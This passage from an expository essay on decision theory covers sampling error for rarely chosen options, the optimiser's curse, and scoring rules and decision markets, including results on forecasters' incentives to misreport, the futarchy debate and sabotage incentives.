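For example, suppose P(a) is 0.001 and the restricted expectation is 0.0005, so E[U|a] is 0.5. If she overestimates the restricted expectation by 0.0001 and underestimates P(a) by the same amount, her estimate of E[U|a] is 0.0006/0.0009, or about 0.67.

If she estimates E[U|a] from n records of past choices, only about nP(a) of them involve option a. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average utility in k independent records of option a differs from E[U|a] by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2kt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of error of about 1.36/√k. The table compares this margin for n = 1,000,000 with the penalty for improbability under exponential scoring, (1/λ) × log(1/P(a)), for two values of λ used earlier.

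| Option probability | Records of the option | 95% margin | Penalty, λ = 10 | Penalty, λ = 46.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 0.30 |

A margin above 1 is uninformative because utility only runs from 0 to 1. At a probability of one in a million, there is also a 37% chance that she has no record of the option, which leaves the sample average undefined (0 divided by 0). To bring the margin down to 0.01, she needs about 18,400 records of the option. If the option's probability is 0.00001, she needs about 1.8 billion records in total.

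### The optimiser's curse

When a chooser compares many noisy estimates, the highest one will tend to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

To see why, let b be the option with the highest true expectation and s the option with the highest estimate. The estimate for s is at least as high as the estimate for b. On average, the estimate for b equals b's true expectation, which is at least as high as the true expectation of s. So on average the estimate for s is at least as high as its true expectation, and strictly higher if noise ever gives a worse option the highest estimate.

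Rare options make the curse much worse. Suppose a chooser has a million records, nearly all of them for a common option with an expectation of 0.6. There are also 100 rare options, each with a probability of 0.00001 and ten records. Each rare option is equally likely to yield 0 or 1. The highest of their 100 sample averages has an expected value of 0.875 and is practically certain to exceed 0.6. So under the plain rule she takes a rare option and gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. If each rare option had 1,000 records, the highest sample average would be only about 0.54, and she would take the common option.

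A chooser with a well-founded prior can avoid the curse by adjusting each estimate for noise. Suppose she has good reason to treat each rare option as if she had already seen 100 records of it averaging 0.5. Nine successes in ten new records would then raise her estimate only to 59/110, or about 0.54. But her estimate now depends mostly on the prior, and she may have little evidence for that prior when the options are unfamiliar.

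### Why the logarithmic penalty has the wrong shape

Exponential scoring also penalizes rare options, but its penalty grows like log(1/P(a)), while the sampling error grows like the square root of 1/P(a). In the example with 100 rare options, a chooser with λ = 46.05 subtracts 0.25 from each rare option's estimate. A rare option with nine successes in ten records then scores 0.65 and beats the common option. At least one rare option does that well about 66% of the time, so she still makes the mistake that often.

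Lowering λ to 10 prevents this mistake, because the penalty of 1.15 is larger than the whole range of utility. But it also subtracts 0.46 from the score of an option with probability 0.01, even though she knows that option's expectation to within 0.014. She could then reject an option that is clearly better, by 0.4. With a logarithmic penalty, a λ low enough to guard against very rare options is therefore too harsh on moderately rare ones.

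The penalty also doesn't depend on how much data she has, even though 100 times as many records would make every margin in the table a tenth as large.

### Choosing by the lower end of the interval

A more direct remedy for sampling error is to rank each option by the lower end of its confidence interval, which is the estimate minus the margin of error. In the example, the rare option with nine successes in ten records gets 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, so she takes the common option. An option with probability 0.0001 and 90 successes in 100 records gets 0.76, so she takes it. With λ = 46.05 she would take the rare option in both cases, and with λ = 10 in neither. With a λ of about 35 she would take it only in the second case, but that value works only for this amount of data.

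If every interval contains the true expectation, this method guarantees that her accuracy loss is at most twice the *best* option's margin, however many poorly measured options are on the list. The chosen option's expectation is at least the lower end of its own interval, which is at least the lower end of the best option's interval. That lower end is at most twice the best option's margin below the best option's expectation.

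If she has 100 options, however, some of the 95% intervals will probably miss their true values. To be 95% sure that none of them misses, she can allow each a 0.05% chance of missing, which widens the margin for ten records from 0.43 to 0.64.

Confidence intervals don't correct for selection. In the lucky-world example, a million records would include about 100 of R, all showing a utility of 0.8. The lower end of the interval is 0.66 for R and 0.60 for N, so the agent still takes R, the worse option. More data only makes her more confident of the utility recorded with R, which differs from the utility that choosing R would cause. The method also entrenches habits, because an option without records gets the lowest possible utility. An agent that has never taken the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem never will. If she expects to face the same choice many times, she may do better to rank options by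 the *upper* end, which leads her to try the ones she knows least about.

### Asking forecasters

A chooser without enough records can pay people who know more for forecasts. The usual tool is a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from her forecast and the outcome. A rule is *strictly proper* if she maximizes her expected payment only by reporting exactly what she believes. One example is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities.

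Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. Traders bet on the result of each option, the decision maker consults the prices and chooses an option, and the organiser cancels the bets on the others. This gives traders little reason to price an unlikely option correctly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an option succeeds, and it trades at $0.40 although the right price is $0.70. A buyer expects to gain $0.30 if the decision maker takes the option. If the chance that she takes it is 0.0001, the expected gain is $0.00003 per contract. A trader would need to buy more than three million contracts to recover $100 spent on research, and her money would be tied up until the decision.

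Worse, traders can influence which bets the organiser cancels. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her according to how much her forecast's quadratic score improves on that of the previous forecast.

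- If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind. She hasn't changed the forecast for wind, so she earns nothing.
- If she corrects the forecast for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

She therefore lies, and the company takes an option she knows is worse. Nobody discovers the lie, because it concerns the option the company didn't take.

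### Othman and Sandholm's result

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. If the decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, gives even a single expert the right incentives. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.5 on average if the decision maker takes the better option and 0.82 if she takes the worse one, because the worse option's outcome is easier to predict. So the expert reports 0.1 for the worse option and 0 for the better one.

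Changing the formula while keeping it symmetric does not help. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) shows that, for a broad class of payments, the expected reward for honesty must be a convex function of the expert's beliefs. A strictly convex function that treats success and failure alike is lowest at a probability of 0.5. The expert can therefore always expect to earn more by steering the decision maker from an option with an even chance of success to one that is almost certain to fail.

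Chen and colleagues prove a more basic limit for decision markets. For honest reporting to be the only best strategy whatever the final forecast, the decision maker must give every option a positive probability of being chosen. Suppose she gives option *a* zero probability. Two experts who disagree only about *a* then expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though it cannot match both of their beliefs.

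### Payments scaled by 1/P(a)

Giving every option a positive probability is also sufficient if the decision maker divides the score by the probability of the option she takes. The division cancels the small chance of payment, so an expert expects to earn as much as she would if each option had its own prediction market and every market paid out.

In the energy example, correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 earns the expert 2/3 of a dollar if solar makes a loss and costs her 2/3 of a dollar if it makes a profit. Given her beliefs, her expected gain is 2/9 of a dollar, or about $0.22. Now suppose the company chooses solar with probability 0.01 and scales the payment by 100. If it chooses solar, the expert gains or loses $66.67. Her expected gain is still $0.22, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. Claiming that wind has no chance now costs her $0.32 on average, whatever effect the claim has on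 the decision, so she tells the truth about both solar and wind.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the marks for the graded question by its chance.

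*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) applies the same method to markets where people trade contracts. Traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every option has one.

The method shares the main drawback of exploration, since the decision maker must sometimes take an option that she believes is bad. Payments also become very uneven. If the company in the energy example chose solar with probability 0.0001, the expert would gain or lose $6,667 when it did, for an overall expected gain of $0.22. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities also expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. The standard deviation of the payment grows like the square root of 1/P(a), as the sampling error does. Scaling the payments restores the forecaster's incentive but doesn't provide more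 information about rare options.

### Remedies without random decisions

Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert only for a recommendation. If the company pays her a fixed share of its profits, for example, she does best by recommending the option with the highest expected profit. The company never has to choose at random, but it learns nothing about the options she doesn't recommend.

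*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using two or more forecasters whose payments add up to zero. The decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast. The paper proves that this is the best option in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable option, because the rivals' forecasts become more accurate too. But the forecasters still have little reason to think carefully about an option that they all expect the decision maker to reject.

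*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that change what they predict. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, so that few cases follow. A conditional forecast, such as "few cases with distancing and many without", can still be correct if it affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. The paper distinguishes being right about options that have positive probability after the forecast from being right about options that have zero probability.

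Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to ensure honesty, even for conditional forecasts, and they offer two repairs. One is to pay the forecaster the decision maker's utility plus a suitably scaled proper score. In the example with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, if the forecaster earns 1 for a success plus a tenth of the quadratic score, she expects 0.55 from reporting honestly and about 0.18 from steering the decision maker to the worse option.

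The other repair is to score only the squared gap between the forecast f and the true probability q, so that predictable options earn no bonus. Nobody observes q, but an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is enough. For example, if someone tries an option twice independently and gets results y₁ and y₂ (1 for success, 0 for failure), then (f − y₁) × (f − y₂) equals (f − q)² on average. Neither repair can test a forecast about an option that nobody takes, since payments can depend only on observed results.

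### The dispute over futarchy

Even with honest traders, a conditional price may be the wrong guide to a decision. Hanson calls government by decision markets *futarchy*. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that it has a "fundamental flaw", because its prices reflect what traders expect *if* a decision happens, not what they think the decision would cause. Suppose replacing a chief executive would slightly raise a company's share price, but traders suspect that the chair secretly wants to ruin the company. Firing the executive would support that suspicion, so traders may expect a lower share price if he is fired than if he stays.

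Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. In one thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser reveals which kind B is a day before trading closes, then flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Before the announcement, traders should pay almost $1 for a contract on B, because they will get a refund if B turns out to be the tails coin. When someone ran this as a real market, traders did bid B far above A, but by the close the prices reflected the coins' true chances.

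In a second version, the organiser may flip a coin before anyone learns about B. Each day, there is a small chance that the market closes immediately and an equal chance that the organiser reveals B's nature, so either event is equally likely to happen first. B's price is the chance of heads given that the organiser flips B, which is 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser therefore flips B, although A is slightly better. By the same calculation, B's price is higher than A's whenever B's chance of heads is above about 43%, so the loss can be much larger than one percentage point.

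In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to make the decision. To avoid this sequence, he says people with inside information should be free to trade, and the organiser should announce the timing of a decision just before making it. Random decisions also remove the bias. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a market with three options (coin A, coin B, or waiting) before each possible decision time.

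A later critic calls futarchy "parasitic" and argues that these precautions are not enough, because traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose a city considers building a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull is a waste of money, but traders believe that the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. Suppose also that strong and weak economies are equally likely, and that welfare is 0.5 higher in a strong one. If approval has a 70% chance in a strong economy and a 30% chance in a weak one, expected welfare is 0.2 higher given approval than given rejection. If the bull itself lowers welfare by 0.05, approval still looks better by 0.15. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip reduces this gap only to 0.14.

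The critic also considers settling bets only when a coin flip makes the decision. Prices should then reflect causal effects, but a firm seeking a government contract could inflate its own price at little risk because its bets would rarely be settled. If coin flips decide 1% of cases and officials otherwise follow the prices 80% of the time, the firm could risk up to about 158 times the contract's value and still expect to profit. This objection is much weaker if the organiser scales payments by 1/P(a), because the firm would then lose far more when its bets were settled. But honest traders would also need enough money to cover the larger payments.

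The bronze bull example depends on traders learning something from approval that they can't already see in the price. A commenter on Dynomight's argument points out that a trader whose bid puts an option in first place can't treat its success as a sign that others know something, since she caused it. Hanson's remedy works if the price just before the decision already reflects what everyone knows, because approval then adds no information. Some bias can remain, though, if traders hold relevant information that they haven't revealed. The critic concedes that the bias shrinks when traders know the state of the economy well.

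There is little evidence from practice. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders overvalued the features that traded at low and intermediate prices, perhaps because they took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Ford may have cancelled some of these markets, which makes the results hard to interpret.

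The two sides of the dispute are closer on improbable options than they appear. Suppose a market on cancer treatments includes amputating a leg. There is a 1% chance that tests will support amputation, in which case it has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise, it has a 5% chance. Doctors will amputate only if the tests support it, so the correct conditional price is $0.95, but amputating today would have only a 5.9% chance of success. Like R's conditional expectation in the lucky-world example, the high price is accurate only while nobody acts on it. If doctors were about to amputate before the tests came back, traders would have good reason to sell.

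### Rewards for making rare events happen

Demski raises a separate concern about traders who can influence events. Suppose a contract on a rare event costs $0.001 and pays $1. Someone who buys it and then causes the event gets back 1,000 times her stake, while someone who bets against the event and prevents it earns about 0.1%. Since destroying things is usually easier than building them, the market may reward sabotage.

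Demski's proposed fix requires a buyer to deposit an extra 1 − 2p when the price p is below 0.5, and she always gets this deposit back. She puts up 1 − p in total and receives 2 − 2p if the event happens, so forcing the event only doubles her money, however low the price. But traders who honestly foresee surprising events also earn a smaller return.

Scaling payments by 1/P(a) makes this concern more serious. For an option with a probability of 0.0001, the decision maker multiplies payments by 10,000, which gives anyone who can tamper with the random draw a strong incentive to do so.
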